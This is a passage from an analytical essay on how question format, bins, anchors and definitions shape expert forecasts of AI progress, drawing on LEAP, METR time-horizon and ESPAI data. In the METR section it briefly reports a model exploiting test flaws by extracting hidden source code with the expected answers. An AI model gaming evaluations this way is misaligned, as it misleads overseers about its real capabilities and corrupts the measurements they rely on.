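That last condition fits AI experts well. LEAP asked experts what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them gave median forecasts of 10% or less, and another quarter gave at least 50%. Bins narrow enough to separate the low forecasts from each other would be a poor fit for the high ones unless the list were very long.

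Some evidence favors asking for probabilities instead of quantiles, though. Abbas and colleagues compared having people judge the probability of fixed values with having them use a probability wheel to find values for fixed probabilities. They reported a slight but consistent advantage for judging probabilities, which was more accurate and a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

### Ranges that are too narrow

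Instead of five quantiles, many surveys ask for a range, such as one that the forecaster is 90% sure contains the truth. The share of these ranges that do contain the truth, called the hit rate, should be 90% but is usually much lower. This error is called overprecision. In a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, the truth fell outside people's 98% ranges about 43% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, shrinking a range that much cuts the hit rate from 90% to 49%, or from 80% to 39%.

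How overconfident people's ranges are depends on how researchers ask for them. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reviews several experiments on this. Soll and Klayman's participants were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave a lower bound and an upper bound separately, each with 90% confidence. The two requests are logically equivalent, because both leave a 10% chance beyond each end. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked some people for both ends and others for only one. Combining the single ends produced wider ranges than those from people who gave both. The likely reason is that thinking about each end separately brings different evidence to mind.

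In experiments by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), people who produced a range for a stated probability were far more overconfident than people who were shown a range and judged how likely it was to contain the truth.

Juslin and colleagues later offered an explanation based on how few cases people can recall. Suppose a forecaster thinks of five similar cases, drawn at random from the right distribution, and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. The true outcome is like a sixth case. Each of the six is equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest, so the outcome falls outside the range 2/6 of the time, for a hit rate of 67%. A range covering every case that came to mind probably feels much safer than that. If someone instead gives the forecaster a range and asks how likely it is to contain the truth, the forecaster can answer with the share of the five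 cases that fall inside it, which is noisy but right on average.

Overprecision also depends on the confidence level the question asks for. In Budescu and Du's study of stock-price forecasts, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right, and 50% ranges were too wide. This pattern would appear if people gave the same range at every confidence level and the truth fell inside it about 70% of the time. Teigen and Jørgensen similarly found that the width of people's ranges hardly changed with the level requested. Some people who had given "90%" ranges later put their confidence in them at 50% or less, and the ranges contained the truth even less often than that.

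The outer two of LEAP's three quantiles form a 50% range, the level at which Budescu and Du's participants were not overprecise. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median 25% quantile was 9% and their median 75% quantile was 28%. Readers who want a 90% range have to take it from a curve that Murphy and colleagues fit to each person's three answers. The team cautions that these curves may be less reliable in the tails, where they extrapolate beyond the respondent's answers.

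Researchers have tried several ways to reduce overprecision. Teigen and Jørgensen found less of it when people first named a lowest and highest plausible value and then said how confident they were that the truth lay between them. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the entire span of possible outcomes into bins, asked participants for the probability of each bin, and worked out the range from those probabilities. This greatly reduced overprecision, and the improvement held up with different spans and bin widths. People who had used the method first also gave less overprecise ranges when they later answered the ordinary 90% question.

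The order of the questions seems to have much less effect. Several procedures for consulting experts ask for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, partly in the hope of making the best guess more accurate. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head, asking half the participants for a best guess first and half for it last. The order had no significant overall effect on accuracy in eight of nine tests, and no effect on how well people's confidence matched their hit rates.

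*Eliciting Expectations* (2024) showed participants the true distribution of percentage changes, such as investment returns, which made their answers easier to grade, and had them report their beliefs in several formats. Participants asked directly for the average gave noisy answers that were much too high, and estimates of spread based on confidence intervals were unreliable. Those who built a full distribution gave better estimates of both the average and the spread. In every format, though, participants accurately reported *differences* between averages and between spreads.

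If that holds for AI, comparisons within a format are more trustworthy than the forecast values themselves. LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 75% for the best FrontierMath score by 2030, and the public gave 50%. The finding that experts expect more progress than the public would then be more reliable than either number.

### How the bins shape the answer

Asking for a probability for every bin may correct overprecision, but the choice of bins changes the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005) called this partition dependence and proposed that people start by giving every bin the same probability, then adjust too little for what they believe. In their studies the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

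The invented forecaster from the table of benchmark records believes that the record at the end of 2028 has a 50% chance of being below 60, a 25% chance of being between 60 and 80, and a 25% chance of being 80 or more. Assume that the forecaster's stated answers are a weighted average of these beliefs (70%) and an equal split across the bins (30%). With three bins, each equal share is 33.3%, so the stated chance of 80 or more is 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 33.3 = 27.5%. If the survey splits the top bin at 90, each equal share falls to 25%, but two bins now cover 80 or more, so its stated chance rises to 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 50 = 32.5%.

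| Bins offered | Below 60 | 60 to 80 | 80 or more, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's belief | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Three bins | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Four bins, with the top split at 90 | 42.5% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Six bins, with the top split at 85, 90 and 95 | 40% | 22.5% | 37.5% |

The forecaster's opinion is the same in every row, but the chance of a score of 80 or more rises by ten percentage points between three bins and six. In general, if an outcome has probability p and takes up k of the N bins, and the weight on equal shares is w, the stated probability is

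(1 − w) × p + w × k/N.

The person who writes the survey chooses k/N. The 30% weight is an assumption, and the real weight will differ between people and topics.

Economists have found similar effects with real bins. In a separate experiment, Eyting and Schmidt found that moving and resizing the intervals strongly affected the average and spread of the distributions people reported. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) found discrepancies within the same people's answers about inflation, and smaller ones for unemployment. They link these to priming by the bins. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, reports that people's stated beliefs depend on an uninformative default created by the question's design. This held in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official inflation surveys, even when payments rewarded honest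 answers.

The tendency to give each bin an equal share of probability may partly explain why the method of Haran, Moore and Morewedge works. Overconfident people put too little probability on the outer bins, and this tendency moves some back. How well the correction works depends on whether the designer chooses a sensible span. The benefit survived changes to the span and the bins, which suggests that the tendency isn't the whole explanation. Making people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored probably helps too.

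Fixed bins work especially badly for quantities that change fast. When inflation jumps, survey designers have to choose between keeping bins that no longer fit and switching to new ones that make the answers hard to compare with earlier ones. AI benchmark scores change faster than inflation. The best score on FrontierMath was 19% when LEAP first asked about it in 2025, and the median expert's forecast for 2030 was 75%. A top bin of "50% or more", which might have looked generous in 2025, would have held most of the experts' probability for 2030. Quantile questions let experts give any value up to the benchmark's maximum.

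LEAP still needs categories for questions that have no natural number. One question asks panelists to divide 100% among six possible levels of AI's impact on society by 2040, based on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver. The average expert gave a 32% chance to the top two levels, where AI matters at least as much as the printing press, and a 16% chance to the bottom two, where it matters no more than the VCR. Equal shares would give each pair 33%, so the experts' answer is well below equal shares at the bottom of the scale but almost the same at the top.

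That might be a coincidence. A split ballot could test this by showing half the panel the current scale and the other half a five-level version with the top two levels merged. If the answers reflect only beliefs, the merged level should get about 32%. If they include a 30% pull toward equal shares, it should get about 28%.

### Anchors

A number that people see before they answer can shift the answer even if it carries no information. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, 2024) tested whether this also happens when people give a whole distribution. They asked 732 Americans to estimate the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on a particular Saturday in 2023. Most participants first said whether the average price was higher or lower than a given figure, $134 for some and $546 for others. Then some gave an average price, and others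 drew a distribution by dragging bars on a chart with 16 bins from $0 to $799.

| | Average after the $134 anchor | Average after the $546 anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stated an average | $292 | $481 | $189 |
| People who drew a distribution | $339 | $418 | $80 |

(The gap in the second row differs from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Drawing a distribution cut the anchor's effect by more than half, but the anchor still changed the distribution's width and shape. The typical standard deviation was $151 with no anchor, $141 after the low one and $134 after the high one. Anchors therefore narrowed people's distributions as well as moving them, which is unhelpful because ranges tend to be too narrow already. The distributions also leaned toward the anchor. People who saw no anchor drew a longer tail toward high prices, and the high anchor nearly eliminated it.

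The bins themselves may have acted as an anchor. The true average price was $279.50, and the people who saw no anchor drew distributions with an average of $363. Equal shares across the 16 bins would give an average of about $400, so a pull toward equal shares could account for some of the error. Holm and colleagues' design can't separate this from the possibility that Americans overestimate what hotels in Rome cost, because nobody stated an average without first seeing an anchor or drawing a distribution.

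Other features of the response form seem to matter less. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt collected forecasts of the results of three economics studies and randomly varied the reference values, the units, the range of the slider, and whether people used a slider or typed their answers. Most of these changes had little effect, but people with wider sliders gave higher forecasts. LEAP's panelists can type their quantiles or drag points on a chart, so the range of the chart's vertical axis could have a similar effect.

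AI surveys rarely show people arbitrary numbers, but they often show a baseline. This is generally a good idea, because a forecaster who knows the current value should do better than one who has to guess it. But the baseline can be wrong. For one question, LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues took the midpoint, 4.1%, as the corrected baseline.

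The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. An expert who got there by expecting ninefold growth from the 2% baseline would have said about 37% if the survey had given a baseline of 4.1%, while one who pictured the workplaces of 2030 and ignored the baseline would still have said 18%. The published forecasts can't show how many experts reasoned each way.

### The tests inside LEAP

By November 2025, Murphy and colleagues had run two experiments on how they ask their questions. One varied the default values in the interactive charts, and the other varied the order of the options within a question. They also planned to vary the wording and order of the questions. That month, Murphy wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that LEAP was including tests of framing and of the response environment to make sure that its results were not too sensitive to them. The team had not yet published any results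 from these tests, but said that it would present them in a later report.

The experiment on defaults bears most directly on the anchoring results. If respondents drag the points on a chart from a starting value, that value could act as an anchor, and Holm and colleagues' results suggest that it would affect the width of the ranges as well as their position. A test of baselines would be just as useful, and easy to add. The survey could give a random half of the panel the 2% figure and the other half 4.1%, or show one half no baseline.

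A large panel can't solve this problem by itself. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that showing all participants the same background information makes the forecasts less independent. Averaging 339 experts' forecasts removes much of the individual noise, but if the experts have all seen the same wrong number, any error it caused remains in the average.

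## One AI trend asked as an event, a date and a number

In spring 2026 LEAP asked its panel about one AI trend, the time horizon, both as a number and as a date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon by collecting software tasks, estimating how long each takes a human expert, and running an AI model on them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 80%. Task length means human working time, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster.

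METR also reports a 50% horizon, which is much longer than the 80% horizon. For GPT-5, in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 5.5 times the 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Both horizons come from figures a forum user posted in *tdko's shortform*.

### The speeds the answers imply

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. They also forecast the year in which a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

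Converting both answers into doubling times makes them comparable. If a horizon grows steadily from a to b in m months, it doubles every m / log₂(b/a) months. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and the survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year, so the horizon would double about every 7 months. Their median year for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.23 doublings, and there are 48 months between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, so the horizon would double about every 39 months.

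| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Doubling time during 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 93 months |

Counting from the middle of the median year instead of its end shortens the last column only to 34, 15 and 89 months.

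The three groups gave similar numbers for the end of 2026, but their dates for reaching eight hours spanned nine years. If each group's 2026 pace continued, all three would reach eight hours between September and December 2027. Superforecasters gave a date about one year later than that, experts three years later and the public ten. Steady growth from 1.5 hours to the experts' forecast of 8 hours at the end of 2030 implies 1.9 hours at the end of 2026, and the public's date of 2037 implies 1.7.

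### Why the dates came out so late

The answers are consistent if progress slows sharply, from a record of 3.4 hours in 2026 to 8 hours in 2030, and some people did expect a slowdown. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It argued that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the computing budget and spending on it could no longer grow as fast. But even the older trend in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) was a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. The experts' dates imply a pace more than five times slower than that.

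*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Time horizons can therefore grow through that range with little improvement in ability, and growth might slow after it. This is little help in forecasting the trend after April 2026, because the 80% record had already passed 30 minutes by then, and Fithian's curve is close to a straight line from there upward.

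A chance of stalling would delay the median date more. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that the horizon never reaches eight hours. The median date is then the year by which 83% of the remaining probability has accumulated (0.50 / 0.60), the same arithmetic as for LEAP's two-part question on artificial general intelligence. That year could easily be well after 2027, but the chance of stalling would barely change the expert's number for the end of 2026.

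The wording of the date question may also have led panelists to give somewhat later dates. A model with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours succeeds less than 80% of the time on longer tasks, so a panelist who took "eight hours or more" literally would require a longer horizon. Some may also have wondered whether METR could measure a horizon that long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and at GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons, an 80% horizon of 8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours.

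Disagreement among the experts can't explain the gap by itself, even though the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Suppose every expert expects steady growth from 1.5 hours, each at a different speed. Those who expect faster growth give both a higher number and an earlier date, so the experts line up in the same order on both questions. The same expert is then the median on both, and the two medians imply the same speed. The same is true of a single expert who is unsure which steady speed is right. To get 7 months and then 39, many panelists must expect the speed to change, or must have approached the two questions differently.

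Forecasters may well have approached the two questions differently. The number question has a natural starting point in the record, and 3.4 hours is a bit more than twice that. The date question uses a threshold of a full working day, more than five times the record, and 2030 is a conveniently round year. Someone who answers by how far off such a machine feels could easily give a date years later than the trend implies. A date question might draw out this kind of caution, but we can't tell from the published medians whether forecasters were being cautious or really expected a slowdown.

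The Forecasting Research Institute could investigate further by computing the change of speed that each answer implies, since panelists answered both questions. A split ballot would be better, with half the panel forecasting the record at the end of 2030 and the other half giving the chance that it is at least eight hours by then. If format makes no difference, the two halves' forecasts should agree.

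### What METR has measured since

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. It had taken less than three weeks for the horizon to pass the public's median forecast for the end of December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was 10% higher, which is less than a month of growth at the pace they implied.

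After that, the measurements become less certain. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other times. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. A 20% change in the 80% horizon would be twice the gap between Mythos Preview and the experts' median.

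OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bigger problem because it exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR 2026). According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, or about two and a half years of progress at the experts' 2026 pace. A clairvoyant asked for "the longest horizon by the end of 2026" would first have to ask how METR treats cheating.

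*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, is METR's latest update. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The human times in the new task suite are mostly estimates.

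There are a few rough ways to turn this into an 80% horizon:

- If the working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5's ratio gives 7.3 hours. The post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, which estimates horizons from other benchmarks, has a ratio of about 7.3 for the launched version of Mythos Preview, and that gives 5.5 hours.
- Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8 and doubling every 3.6 months, the record reaches eight hours in early October 2026.
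- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an extrapolation from a general capability index that gives 26.7 hours for September 1.

METR measured none of these figures, and they differ by a factor of five. But all of them are well above 3.5 hours, and they suggest that AI reached the eight-hour mark in 2026 or will soon after. If so, the experts' number was too low by a factor of 1.6 to 8, and their date is about four years late. Extrapolating from their number at the pace it implied gave late 2027, which looks closer than the date they gave directly.

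Naam quotes the 26.7-hour figure to argue against it. At the same success rate, OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for their own staff's real work are about 12 and 9 minutes. Panelists who took "software tasks" to mean that kind of work may have had better reasons for forecasting 2030 than the benchmark suggests.

A single forecaster can underestimate AI progress just as a panel can. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year (median; 20th to 80th percentile range, 15 to 40 hours). Cotra had started from the long-run trend and adjusted it slightly upward. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours) and raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

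A forecaster who expects slow progress should give a much wider range of dates than one who expects fast progress, even if both are equally uncertain about the level of time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. A shift of that size moves a date by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by almost four years at the experts' doubling time of 39 months.

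### Numbers that have come due

LEAP's fourth survey, which closed on December 20, 2025, asked for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore at least 19 points too low. If the survey had instead asked when the score would reach 33%, the same experts' median would have been the end of 2030, which is five years too late.

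The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a note beneath the post, the test had only 15, so each is worth almost 7 points and a score of 33% means five solved. Earlier models together had already solved three, though none had solved more than one.

Forecasts in the AI 2025 survey were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed the forecasts of 421 people whom the website AI Digest had recruited around the end of 2024, mostly through its newsletter and social media. The last column of the table shows the change they expected divided by the actual change, so 1 is perfect and anything lower is an underestimate.

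| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Expected ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
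| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

(OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which lifted the starting scores on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%. Later respondents had less to predict.)

The revenue question gave forecasters an outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline shown. Applying the same multiple to the correct baseline gives about $22 billion, which would close $6 billion of the $14 billion gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The remaining $8 billion comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

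The same people answered event questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three related events are a very small sample. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

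Epoch AI thinks some forecasters made the same mistake when forecasting a number, the Cybench score, and an event involving biological and similar risks, to which they gave a low probability. They expected labs to avoid reporting dangerous abilities. For the biological and similar risks, Epoch AI considers this only a small part of the explanation and thinks the bigger error was underestimating how much models could help non-experts. Both are mistakes about AI labs and models, and either could distort an answer in any format.

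Participants in XPT also underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved. Before ChatGPT came out, superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY). Domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. These are all quantity questions, so the format can't explain why forecasters were too cautious on some and too bold on others.

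XPT contains one hint of a format effect. Forecasters were asked for the *year* in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, and both groups had given higher probabilities to each of the three benchmark scores. This fits the idea that forecasters are more cautious when asked for a date, but winning gold was also a different and probably more surprising achievement.

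Good forecasts of numbers are also weak evidence of whose dates to trust. In the AI 2025 survey, half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and those with early dates tended to forecast higher scores on FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the aggregate's good benchmark record would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030. It also reports that people with dates up to 2030 and those with later dates forecast about equally well. One reason, as Epoch AI points out, is that someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still give a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

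### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel whether AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

As an event forecast, 60% did fairly well, with a Brier score of 0.16. If the chance of success is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, which puts the median date around 2037, more than a decade after the proof. The score also depends heavily on the deadline. With the same beliefs and a deadline at the end of 2027, the expert would have said about 12% and scored a much worse 0.78. With a distant deadline, forecasters who expect the event eventually can score well even if they badly misjudge when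 it will happen.

ESPAI's 2023 round asked about a similar milestone in its two date formats, but it asked when AI *could* solve such a problem. AI would normally be able to solve a problem before it actually does, so ESPAI's dates should be earlier than dates for an actual proof. LEAP's question also counts substantial help, which should come earlier still. Any gap between the two surveys would therefore reflect differences in both format and definition, and a single proof isn't enough to separate their effects.

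### Matched questions in a simulated world

With real outcomes, it is hard to separate the effect of question format from the effects of the subject, the forecasters and the deadline. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids some of this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game in which civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight each other. The researchers pause each game at turn 60, and a language model reads a report on the state of the game and forecasts what will happen between turns 90 and 270. The game then continues, so every question has an answer almost immediately.

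Many of the benchmark's questions come in pairs. "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" is an event question, and "How many cities will Komi have at turn 240?" is its quantity version, which the model answers with five quantiles. The benchmark has 4,655 event questions and 2,310 quantity questions from 11 games. Lee and colleagues grade events by Brier score and quantities by the continuous ranked probability score, which they divide by a fixed range for each type of quantity, such as 40 for cities. Lower scores are better on both measures.

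They looked closely at nine models. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. The models' ranking depended on the question format. On events, GPT-5.1 had the best score (0.220) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst (0.313). On quantities, o3 had the best (0.283) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst (0.590). All nine could answer questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the errors.

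Scores also worsened much more with distance for quantities than for events. From turn 90 to turn 270, the average event score went from 0.205 to 0.264, while the average quantity score went from 0.134 to 0.639, nearly five times as high. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A forecaster with no idea can always say 50% on an event and score 0.25, but the penalty for a wrong number keeps growing as the possible outcomes spread out. For the last turns, the models would have scored better on events by always answering 50%. Their quantiles were also overprecise, and by the last two time points about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantile.

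None of this shows that one format gets better answers from the same model. The event questions use ten templates and the quantity questions use six, and some event questions compare civilizations and have no quantity version. The difference in rankings could come from the mix of questions or the scoring rules as much as from the format. Lee and colleagues leave that difference to separate work.

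They also don't report whether each model's paired answers agree, although this is the test most relevant to surveys and it needs no new data. If a model's median for Komi is 22 cities and its 75% quantile is 28, a straight line between them puts the chance of more than 25 at about 37%. If the same model answers 60% to the event question, its answers are inconsistent regardless of the outcome.

Few people have taken part so far. Ten participants answered 24 quantity questions, and their combined forecast scored 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 from spreading probability equally over the bins. They filled in bins while the models gave quantiles, so comparing people with models also mixes two formats. The game has fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting it may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries.

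The benchmark has no date questions yet, although they could be written about the game. Komi could pass 25 cities and then lose some to an enemy before turn 240, so "When will Komi first have more than 25 cities?" would not match "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" The questions would match if they used the highest number of cities Komi has held so far, because that number never falls. Asking about it as an event, a date and a number would repeat LEAP's comparison, with answers available the same day.

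## Defining what is forecast: tasks, occupations, scenarios and panel votes

Matched questions about the number of cities in Komi are easy to write because the quantity is unambiguous. Surveys about advanced AI have to define their milestones in words, and two definitions that look alike may describe different events. The resulting difference in answers can be mistaken for a framing effect. Survey reports also sometimes present an answer about one thing as if the question had been about another.

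### Every task or every occupation

In all three rounds of ESPAI, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI decades before they reached a 50% chance of FAOL. Grace and colleagues give these years:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation, with otherwise similar wording. The FAOL question first defines when a single occupation is fully automatable, then asks when all occupations will be.

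The survey assigned people to the two questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap. The date format can't explain it either, because half the respondents got each format and the dates above combine both halves.

There is a good case that the HLMI and FAOL questions are one question asked in two ways. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. So anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet every time, the forecasts put FAOL later than HLMI. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has traces of both interpretations. It refers readers to a section called "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL", but that section is titled "Differences between HLMI and FAOL".

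If the two questions do mean the same thing, something around them must have moved the answers. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the FAOL respondents may have been allowing for wars and other catastrophes. But that would explain the gap only if researchers thought a major disruption to science was at least 70% likely within 24 years, which hardly anyone can have meant. A straight line between the FAOL forecasts of 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116 gives about 15% by 2047, when HLMI has a 50% chance if there is no disruption. If the two are the same event, its overall chance can't be lower than 50% times the chance of no disruption, so the chance of no disruption could be 30% at most.

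The other candidate is the set of questions that came just before FAOL. Respondents first forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast when machines would be able to replace workers in it. The most common category was computing and mathematics, their own line of work, with 91 answers.

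FAOL arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable, and HLMI only when the last task does. The FAOL respondents had just thought about what might come last, and the HLMI respondents may not have, so the FAOL answers may be more careful. Other 2023 results also suggest that people answering the HLMI question overlooked the hardest tasks. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than any of the survey's 39 narrow tasks, the last of which, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, they expected in 27 years. But they expected HLMI, which requires machines that can do everything surgeons do, in only 24 years.

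The argument that the two questions differ in meaning rests partly on testing by Grace and colleagues, who found it possible that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". People might also have answered the FAOL question with the date when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. A "task" may also sound short and well specified, while a job includes working out what needs doing. Someone who reads the words in these ways can expect HLMI long before FAOL without contradiction.

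Still, even if HLMI covered only mental work, it would include research on robots. Respondents would have to believe that machines better than any human engineer would need about 69 years to develop a capable robot plumber.

The FAOL date is also less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Part of the reason may be that the fixed-years format asked about dates only up to 50 years ahead. For respondents given that format, a 50% date of 2116 comes mostly from the shape of the fitted curve.

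The survey also asked researchers how far their own area had moved toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a third estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But human-level performance should come earlier in one area than in all of them, and the extrapolation ignores any acceleration.

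Both causes probably contribute to the gap, but their effects can't be separated because the two sets of questions differ in the definition, the instruction about disruption and the examples all at once. A headline that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 therefore gives only one of two very different answers, and pooling the two answers into one estimate assumes that they mean the same thing.

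### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. These are some of the details:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
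| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Ready to publish after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any American home, as fast as most people | Do this in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
| Research | People still make almost all breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | Years of work take months, weeks or days |

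The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to hold the vote in December 2030. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". For "rapid", the median answer was 20%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 10% to 30%.

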